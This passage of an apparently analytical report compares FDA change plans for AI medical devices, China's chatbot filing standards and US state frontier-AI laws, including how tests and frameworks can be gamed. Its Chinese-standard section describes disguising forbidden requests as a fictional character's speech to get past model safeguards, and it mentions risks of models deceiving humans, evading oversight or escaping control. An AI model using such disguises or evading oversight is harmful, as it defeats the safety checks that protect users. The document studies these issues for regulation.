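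Suppose the original classifier catches 90 percent of malignant lesions but flags 30 percent of harmless ones. The maker wants to retrain it to flag fewer harmless lesions, and the FDA agrees that its sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it catches, may fall by up to 3 percentage points. The retrained version must flag significantly fewer harmless lesions and still catch at least 87 percent of malignant ones. Because any test set is a sample, the plan requires the whole 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 87 percent. For a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* malignant lesions, the interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

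| Malignant lesions in the test | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Sensitivity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 364 | 91% | 88.2% to 93.8% | Met |
| 400 | 356 | 89% | 85.9% to 92.1% | Not met |
| 2,000 | 1,780 | 89% | 87.6% to 90.4% | Met |

The last two versions have the same measured sensitivity, but only the larger test rules out an unacceptable loss. A small test counts against the maker because the maker has to prove that the device is still good enough. It would help the maker if the rule blocked an update only when a test proved that the device had become worse. Many evaluation plans for frontier models are closer to this weaker rule, since the developer releases the model unless tests show that it is dangerous.

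In the monitor example, the FDA has the maker compare each new version with the original device. If the maker could compare each version with the one before, five updates that each lost 2 points would all fall within the margin, and sensitivity would drop from 90 to 80 percent. Similarly, under the U.S. Code, a maker that seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under that device's plan.

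A maker could also keep retraining until a version passed by luck. A classifier whose true sensitivity is exactly 87 percent has about a 2.5 percent chance of meeting the condition. If the maker trained 20 such classifiers and tested each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or about 40 percent. Reusing the same images causes a different problem, because the maker gradually learns what they contain. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this but lets them choose the method.

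### Changes outside the plan

The FDA's other hypothetical cases show where it draws the line.

| Change | Does it follow the plan? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software runs on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specification, and passes the planned test | Yes | The maker releases it and keeps a record |
| The same software analyses images from a heat-sensing camera | No, the plan doesn't mention such cameras | New submission |
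| The maker offers the software directly to patients instead of to doctors | No, this brings risks the plan did not consider | New submission |
| The retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this | No, the plan has no test for predictions | New submission |
| Ventilator software improves as planned, but the maker tests it against a different reference standard | No, the change is in the plan but the test is not | New submission likely |

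A reference standard is the accepted source of correct answers, such as a biopsy for a skin lesion. The ventilator case is the most similar to that of a developer that runs three attempts instead of ten. The manufacturer made the planned change, but it can't rely on the plan because it tested the change differently from how the plan specified.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that nobody may ship across state lines. The FDA can seize such devices or ask a court to stop their sale. A maker can skip a planned change without departing from the plan, and one that thinks a departure is insignificant can discuss it with the agency.

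A maker that follows the plan decides for itself whether an update has passed, and files the evidence in its own records. The FDA does not intend to re-examine those updates in the maker's next application. The arrangement therefore depends on honest record-keeping, as delegated certification did at Boeing. But because the plan lists the permitted changes, a maker would find it harder to present an unlisted change as part of the existing system than Boeing did with MCAS.

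### Adapting the plans to frontier models

Salvador's proposal has no fixed rule for how much a developer must retest after retraining a released model, and a change plan could provide one. Suppose the model in the invented cyber plan solved 12 of the 40 tasks before release. An approved change plan might allow monthly retraining on customer-service conversations as long as the score stayed at 15 or below. The developer could release an update that scored 14, but one that scored 17 would go to the regulator, even though 17 is below the danger threshold of 20.

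Such a rule works even if no two developers' scores are comparable, because it compares a model only with its own earlier version. The developer has to keep the test the same. If the developer also improved the harness between the two tests, it would have to run the original model in the new harness to measure how much of the rise from 12 to 17 came from retraining.

Trial agreements would need stronger terms than drug sponsors get, at least where AI developers don't need approval. Device law has a precedent. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA, acting for the health secretary, can agree to clinical protocols for devices it has designated for expedited review. These protocols are "binding on the Secretary and the sponsor", with the same exception for a substantial scientific issue.

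Intended use is much harder to transfer to frontier AI. The FDA keeps change plans within a device's intended use because it believes it could rarely judge a new use in advance. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. A developer can forbid hacking in its terms of service, but an attacker will ignore them. In the monitor example, the maker needs a new submission because it wants to advertise the new ability. If retraining gave a frontier model a new ability to design pathogens, the danger would be the same whether or not the developer advertised that ability, and a change plan that tested only for hacking would not detect it.

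The FDA faces a version of this problem with medical devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change policy and is open for comment until October 19. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the agency thinks these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, and is considering benchmarks as part of its review. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the approach as competency-based.

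Many such devices run on another company's model, which the device maker can't fully inspect. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. Approval would still be tied to a particular use, a feature that frontier regulation lacks.

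A general-purpose model also often lacks a reference standard. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older medical software with systems that write text. Developers of one system for detecting diabetic eye disease could check it against the majority verdict of at least seven specialists on each photograph. When a model answers medical questions in free text, its developers have no single right answer to check it against.

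Some frontier tests don't have this problem. In a capture-the-flag task, a model either finds the flag or doesn't, so a change plan based on such tasks could work much like the plan for the skin classifier. But a test of whether a model gives a novice useful advice on making a pathogen needs someone to judge the advice, and experts may disagree. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

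Developers increasingly use AI models as graders because human experts are too slow. Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example of a grader that looks reliable but is useless for detecting rare dangers. Clinicians judge 5 of 100 medical notes unsafe. The grader passes all 5 and fails 5 safe notes, yet it still agrees with the clinicians on the other 90. Real graders have shown similar weaknesses. In an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care, AI graders that were asked for a simple pass or fail verdict passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

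The FDA's guidance on change plans calls for justified reference standards and for test data kept separate from development, but Abou Mrad and colleagues note that it sets no thresholds for AI graders. They propose that when a maker chooses an update because an AI grader scored it highly, clinicians or other assessors independent of that grader should test the update before release. Otherwise, the maker may be favoring updates with mistakes that the grader fails to detect.

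An AI grader's results also depend on its instructions. In an audit of three commercial systems that write up doctors' consultations, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. A change plan for a frontier model would therefore have to specify the grading model and its exact instructions, as well as the pass mark.

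## China's filing rules: numerical minimums for tests that providers build themselves

China's internet regulator uses a standard that sets the same pass marks for every public chatbot, whereas the FDA lets each device maker propose its own. Under the Chinese standard, at least 90 percent of the answers sampled in a test must be acceptable. But the company that offers the chatbot, which Chinese law calls the provider, writes the test questions itself.

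### Who has to file, and with whom

The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the measures jointly with six other government bodies in July 2023. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and let its own engineers use it without filing anything, whereas Salvador's scheme would require consent before training began.

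Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures don't define the phrase, which is broad enough to cover any popular chatbot.

A provider goes through roughly these steps:

1. It builds banks of test questions, tests its model and its training data, and writes an assessment report. It can also hire an outside firm to do the assessment.
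2. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for legal review all sign the report.
3. It submits the materials to its local internet office. For companies in Shanghai this is the municipal office, as Mok (2024), in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, explains.
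4. The provincial-level office passes the filing up to the national CAC, according to a guide for local companies, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.
5. The CAC adds the service to a public list with a filing number, and the provider displays the model's name and number in its product.

A company whose app only calls a model that has already been through this process registers with the local office instead. The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by October 31, 2026. At the end of 2024 there were 302 filed services and 105 registered apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The CAC added 133 services in September and October 2026. Its notice doesn't include the number of applicants it rejected.

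### How close filing comes to approval

On paper, filing is weaker than approval. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers to file under 2022 rules on algorithms, which already covered algorithms for "generation and synthesis" (Sidley's translation, *China Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations*, 2022). Article 24 of those rules, as quoted by the Guangzhou government, gives providers ten working days after starting a service to file. Read literally, this requires them to notify the regulator after launch. Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately covers services that need an administrative permit under other laws, so the drafters apparently did not regard filing as a permit.

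Officials seem to apply the rules more strictly than this. The Guangzhou guide distinguishes the algorithm filing from a second filing for large models, which it calls a filing for going online. The Shanghai notice applies when a service "is to be offered to the public". A 2024 technical document also barred providers from building a service on another company's unfiled model.

Distributors can also press providers to comply. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the necessary licences. Its explanation, quoted in 解 and 赵 (2023), *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, cited earlier rules on synthetic media.

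In effect, a provider needs the national CAC to accept its filing. This is a form of approval, though a much less transparent one than aircraft certification. The Interim Measures don't list the grounds on which the CAC may reject a filing or require it to publish its reasons. If a provider breaks the measures and no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

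### The minimum figures

Two documents contain the numerical minimums. The first is TC260-003, which China's national committee on cybersecurity standards released in February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

The second is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which followed the first and took effect on November 1, 2025. The Chinese original is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), and the English translation is CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, but its introduction says it supports the management of filings, so a provider that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it.

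Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are badly wrong answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of these risks.

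| Item | Minimum | Status in 2024 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question bank | 2,000 questions | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Risks covered by the main bank | All 31 | Required | Reference appendix |
| Questions per risk | 50 for each of the first 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Sample drawn at random from the main bank | 1,000 questions | Required | Reference appendix |
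| Acceptable answers | 90% | Required | Required |
| Bank of questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on the first 17 risks | Size recommended, coverage required | Reference appendix |
| Refusals in a sample of 300 of these | 95% | Required | Reference appendix |
| Bank of questions the model should answer | 500 questions | Size recommended | Reference appendix |
| Refusals in a sample of 300 of these | No more than 5% | Required | Reference appendix |

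A model that refused everything could do very well on the main bank, because a refusal normally contains none of the 31 risks. The 5 percent cap on refusing questions that a model should answer rules this out. Those questions must also cover sensitive subjects, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't simply program its model to avoid politics.

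Both documents forbid providers from using a training data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 training data items, at least 96 percent must be free of such content.

Fewer of the 2025 standard's numbers are binding than the table might suggest. Its main text requires the 90 percent rate and, in general terms, requires models to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix that the State Administration for Market Regulation labels as informative, so these minimums for the test are only advisory.

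The 2024 document made more of the figures compulsory but did not explicitly bar a provider that missed one from filing. The provider marked each provision as met, not met or not applicable. If it failed one, it had to explain why, and could argue that another measure worked equally well or describe how it planned to comply later. Its overall conclusion was then "partially met" instead of "fully met". The officials who read the report decided what happened to a provider that reported 88 percent.

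### What the provider chooses

The provider writes every question and decides how hard to make it. It also writes the procedure for judging whether an answer contains one of the risks, and builds the keyword lists and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for automatic checks. It decides whether to ask each question more than once and whether to try the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. Neither document sets a minimum for repeated questions or for these tricks, though both can change scores a great deal.

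Both documents fix one part of the test setup by defining model-generated content as the model's own output before any other processing. A provider therefore can't reach 90 percent by adding a separate filter that deletes bad answers before users see them.

The provider can also choose how to distribute the questions. The recommended minimums per risk add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, and the other 870 can go to whichever risks the model handles best. There is no pass mark for individual risks. If a provider has 20 questions on each of the seven violations of individual rights, its model could answer all 140 unacceptably and still have an expected score of 93 percent, as long as it answered the other 1,860 acceptably.

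Neither document requires the provider to keep its test questions out of training. The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again. It doesn't mention keeping a separate set of questions for the final assessment, which would be an obvious safeguard and is similar to what the FDA asks of device makers.

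### One model, two question banks

A hypothetical example shows how much test results depend on the questions. Two assessors test the same model, each with a bank of 2,000 questions. Both banks have 60 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 70 on each of the other 14, so they meet every recommended minimum on size and coverage.

Some of the questions ask openly for something forbidden, such as an essay praising a terrorist group. The others disguise the request, for instance by asking for the same praise in a speech by a character in a novel. The model gives acceptable answers to 98 percent of the direct questions but only 70 percent of the disguised ones.

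| | Easy bank | Hard bank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Disguised questions | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 | 0.9 × 980 + 0.1 × 700 = 952 | 0.5 × 980 + 0.5 × 700 = 840 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

If a share *h* of the questions is disguised, the expected score is 98 − 28*h* percent, which stays above 90 as long as *h* is below about 29 percent. A provider that knew its model's weakness could keep *h* below that level. An honest provider could also end up with the easy bank, because direct questions are quicker to write. A provider that looks hard for disguised requests risks failing.

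Scores from different providers are therefore not comparable. A model that scores 95 percent on one company's bank may be more likely to produce forbidden content than a model that scores 88 percent on another's. Even one provider's scores may not be comparable over time, because both documents advise updating the bank at least once a month.

The 90 percent rule also does not account for sampling error. A model that gives 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, although the 95 percent confidence interval is about 88 to 92 percent. If the rule required the whole interval to lie above the minimum, as the plan for the skin-lesion classifier does, the model would need 918 acceptable answers.

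### How officials could detect an easy bank

Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, providers must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials technical help. The 2025 standard is meant for regulators and outside assessors as well as providers. Its appendix specifies which records an assessor should examine, how many to sample and which staff to interview.

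These checks could expose a provider that invented its results, but they are much less likely to expose one whose question bank is easy, because the assessor draws the 1,000 questions from that bank. In the example, an inspector who repeated the test with the easy bank would also get a score of about 95 percent. The inspector could notice how few questions were disguised, but the standard sets no minimum number of disguised questions.

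Officials could find the problem quickly by putting their own questions to the model. Neither the Interim Measures nor either standard mentions such a test. Journalists have reported that officials do question models themselves during the filing process, but outsiders have no published question set or pass mark by which to judge how demanding this is. Bit Wise remarked in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that debate about the rules had concentrated on their text and neglected how officials apply them. If the CAC does have a demanding secret question bank, that bank sets the real minimum, and a provider has a strong reason to make its own at least as hard.

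### Weapons and loss of control

The tests mainly cover what a model says to ordinary users. The 31 risks do not include the one in the invented cyber plan, that a model could break into a company's network unaided. An assessor could perhaps count instructions for hacking or making a weapon as "other content prohibited by laws", but a provider could fill that category with questions about gambling and still satisfy the rules. A question bank also tests only what the model writes, not whether it can carry out an attack.

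The 2024 document mentioned severe risks but set no test questions or pass marks for them. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard dropped this passage, but it requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

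The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which the same standards committee helped produce, covers severe risks more fully, including loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance, and it sets no pass mark for providers on either risk.

Extending the existing test to weapons would not work well. A minimum of 90 percent acceptable answers allows 100 unacceptable ones in 1,000. That may be tolerable when the worst outcome is an offensive joke, but a single reliable recipe for a pathogen could be a disaster. A useful rule for such dangers would have to allow far fewer failures and require much more effort to find rare ones.

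### Arguments for and against numerical floors

The drafters argue that generative AI has created many new risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. Numerical minimums also have the advantages that Schuett and colleagues see in precise rules. They suit an agency that processes two filings a day and could hardly negotiate a separate plan with each applicant the way the FAA does. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, so large developers presumably consider the figures achievable.

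Critics can point to the gaming that Schuett and colleagues associate with such rules, and the two question banks show how easy it would be here. This criticism is weaker against the minimums for effort than against the minimum for results. An inspector can count 2,000 questions and check that they cover 31 risks, and a provider that has to write them will probably discover some failures it would otherwise have missed. The 90 percent rate depends on how difficult the questions are, which the EU's code of practice tries to control by describing how good a test must be.

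Some objections concern the aims of the rules. CSET notes that some of the risks they cover, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, are recognised internationally, while others reflect China's tightly censored internet. A critic of that censorship would see better enforcement of the minimums as a drawback.

CSET also doubts that the stricter parts of the 2025 standard can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly. The standard requires a provider to repeat its own assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important", so a provider in a hurry can skip the assessment by deciding that an update is unimportant.

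## American state laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois each require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a standing document on how they assess and manage severe risks across all their models. The state's attorney general can enforce a developer's own framework, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow it. None of the three states sets pass marks of the kind China uses.

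California was the first state to legislate. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, was meant to implement their recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis described it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two laws because it requires a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

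### Coverage, dates and penalties

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the bill tracker GovBuddy, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same threshold.

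Only a "large" developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to write a framework. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must still publish basic facts about it at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about its risks. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore train a model above the threshold without writing a framework.

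| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Contents of the framework | The developer's approach to ten subjects | The same ten subjects, "in detail" | As in California |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Material changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
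| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |

For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. None of the statutes explains how to count violations. If a developer ran three attempts instead of ten on each of 40 tasks, a court might count one violation or 40.

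New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. The agencies may ask for more information. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

A framework must address catastrophic risks, which all three laws define narrowly. A risk is catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model's contribution must come from giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

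The risk in the invented cyber plan may therefore fall outside these laws. A break-in at one mid-sized company would rarely cost $1 billion, and a criminal who directs the model closely is arguably providing human oversight. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists "autonomous cyberattacks" under SB 53, whereas the EU's code covers offensive hacking in general.

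Unlike China's filing rules, the state laws cover a developer's use of its own models. The framework must address the risks of internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

### Ten subjects and how little a developer can say about them

The three laws list the same ten subjects. The right-hand column of the table below contains invented answers from a developer that wants to commit to as little as possible.

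| Subject | Minimal answer |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practice | "We review published standards and adopt those we find useful." |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how the developer assesses whether a model has reached them | "Our experts set thresholds and test against them with suitable methods." |
| Safeguards that follow from the results | "We apply safeguards in proportion to the risk." |
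| Review of the results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | "Senior staff consider the results before each launch." |
| Use of outside assessors | "We involve outside assessors where they would add value." |
| Updates to the framework | "We revise the framework when circumstances change." |
| Security of unreleased models against theft or tampering | "We follow good industry practice." |
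| Critical safety incidents | "A dedicated team investigates incidents and reports them." |
| Internal governance | "An executive is responsible for this framework." |
| Risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | "We monitor internal use for unusual behaviour." |

All ten are content requirements. Only the second directly concerns the design of evaluations, and it doesn't mention elicitation, the harness or the number of attempts. The first requires a developer to describe how it incorporates standards, but doesn't name a standard the developer must meet. An attorney general could argue that a very thin answer doesn't describe an approach at all, and a court would then have to decide how much description is enough.

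New York's version is somewhat stricter because it requires developers to describe their tests "in detail", and "suitable methods" is hard to defend as a detailed description. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which the department could presumably use to specify what "in detail" means for a test. The statute explicitly lets the department consider further reporting and publication requirements but doesn't mention standards for the tests themselves.

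### The minimums that survived and the one that didn't

The firmest minimum requirements in the three laws concern reporting. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Schuett and colleagues thought precise rules already made sense for duties of this kind.

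The transparency report still reveals little about the quality of a test. A developer could state in its summary that a model stayed below the cyber threshold without giving the model's score, number of attempts or tools. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries to make developers' claims easier to verify. This would help researchers collect the results but not compare them, because each developer has its own tasks and thresholds.

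The ban on misleading statements comes closest to setting a minimum standard for the quality of evaluations. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tested its model with only one attempt per task and no tools, then announced that the model could not carry out serious attacks, the state could argue that the claim was unreasonable given that evidence. But a company can avoid this problem by making weaker claims about its model.

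New York enacted a minimum safety requirement and then removed it. The original act prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's summary, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. That requirement would have done more to make test results comparable than anything in the current state laws, because an outside team could have run one developer's test on another's model. The amendments repealed the original article before it took effect, and the replacement text contains neither requirement.

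Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the ban, because a developer could not know in advance which risks a court would consider too great. It applies much less to the record-keeping duty, which was reasonably specific. Legislators could also have addressed the objection by defining the standard more closely, as the EU's code does for some aspects of testing, instead of dropping the standard.

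### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A law can require a developer to follow its own framework and still let the developer rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development of more powerful models if the company did not have adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that pausing would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on.

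SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks and did not prevent this. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a document it does not present as its legal framework. The state might argue that SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage catastrophic risks, and that the voluntary policy also fits that definition.

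Even if the pledge had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it. SB 53 would have required the company to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. Anthropic could not lawfully have left the pledge in its framework and ignored it. But SB 53 binds a developer only to the current text of its framework, so a developer that promises to do something in two years can remove the promise before then.

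The 30-day period also creates uncertainty, because the statutes do not specify whether the old published framework or the new unpublished one binds a developer before it publishes an amendment. Suppose a framework promises ten attempts per task. On Monday the developer's managers change this to three, on Tuesday its engineers run the test, and on Wednesday the company releases the model, but it publishes the amendment four weeks later. A rule that changes take effect only on publication, and never apply to a model already in testing, would close this gap while still letting developers change their methods.

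It makes sense to allow amendments because test methods for frontier models quickly become outdated, and a developer that could never withdraw a commitment would make very few. The FDA lets device makers change their plans but reviews the changes before they take effect. California instead requires developers to explain their changes publicly, which works only if a company that gives a bad justification loses customers, staff or political goodwill.

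### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but was taking a precautionary approach and deploying its most comprehensive cybersecurity safeguards to date (Fortune, 2026).

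Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had broken SB 53. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had classed the model as high risk but did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

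OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report that accompanied the model. According to a second Fortune article (2026), that report stated that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

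On the Midas Project's reading of the ambiguous phrase, an investigator needs only records showing that OpenAI rated the model "high" and whether the safeguards existed on the day of release. OpenAI's reading also requires the investigator to establish whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. That takes another evaluation, with its own tasks, elicitation and threshold, and SB 53 leaves the design of that evaluation to OpenAI.

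SB 53 excuses reasonable good-faith statements, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to comply with its framework, so an honest misreading would not be a complete defence. To win a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, the attorney general would still have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct. If the safety report changed the framework's meaning, OpenAI could argue that it had amended the framework, which the law permits if the developer publishes a justification.

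As of early October 2026, California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over the complaint, or any other case under SB 53. Officials may be investigating privately, so the lack of a public case isn't evidence that they reject the allegation. Without a case, developers have no ruling on how courts will read an ambiguous framework. Only the attorney general can seek one, because SB 53 doesn't let private groups sue for these penalties.

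### Illinois's auditors and California's verifiers

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency and reporting. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

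The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to enforce the framework. It must also explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

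If the framework in the invented example commits the developer to ten attempts per task and the test logs contain only three, a competent auditor should find the discrepancy and would then have to decide whether it is a material deviation. If the framework commits the developer only to "appropriate elicitation", the auditor could report full compliance from the same logs. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough or to run its own tests.

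If this law had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have seen internal documents, unavailable to the Midas Project, about what OpenAI originally meant by the disputed sentence. However, an annual audit can come up to a year after a model's release, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which sets a minimum quality for the audit but not for the developer's tests. Accountants have such standards for company finances, but frontier AI safety auditing is a much younger field, so the first auditors will have to work out what thorough checking involves.

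In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which deals with independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems under state oversight, and AB 1405, which deals with the registration of AI auditors. State oversight of verifiers can address a weakness of the Illinois arrangement, which lets a developer hire any firm that meets the act's general conditions. A state that licenses or registers verifiers can remove the bad ones, and developers, insurers and courts can find out who is qualified. But a qualified verifier still needs a standard to check against, and if that standard is the developer's own framework, the check will be no stricter than the framework.

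### Does compulsory planning change what firms do?

Frontier AI laws are too new, and cover too few companies, to measure their effects. The best evidence comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. By the 1990s, 14 states had required manufacturing plants to study how they used these chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution, but did not specify the methods or the size of the reduction.

Lori Bennear (2007), an environmental economist, tested the effect of these laws in *Are management-based regulations effective?* She used data on just over 31,000 plants from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the pounds of listed chemicals that plants report releasing. She compared changes in releases at plants under planning laws with changes at plants in other states. This controls for lasting differences between plants and for national trends, such as new federal rules.

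Releases from plants under planning laws fell to roughly 30 percent below those of similar plants without such laws. If a plant without a planning law cut its releases from 100,000 pounds to 80,000, a similar plant with one would have cut them to about 56,000. The regulated plants were also more likely to report changes that prevented waste at its source. But the effect seemed to fade after about six years, perhaps because plants made the cheapest improvements first.

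The data limit what the study can prove. Plants reported their own figures, and they measured chemicals in pounds, so a switch to a smaller quantity of a more poisonous chemical would look like progress. States that adopted planning laws may also have differed in other ways, such as having stricter inspections. Plants below certain thresholds did not have to report at all. Bennear's later paper on Massachusetts, *What do we really know?* (2008), estimated that up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline could reflect plants that had stopped reporting, so part of the apparent success of any such law may be due to missing reports.

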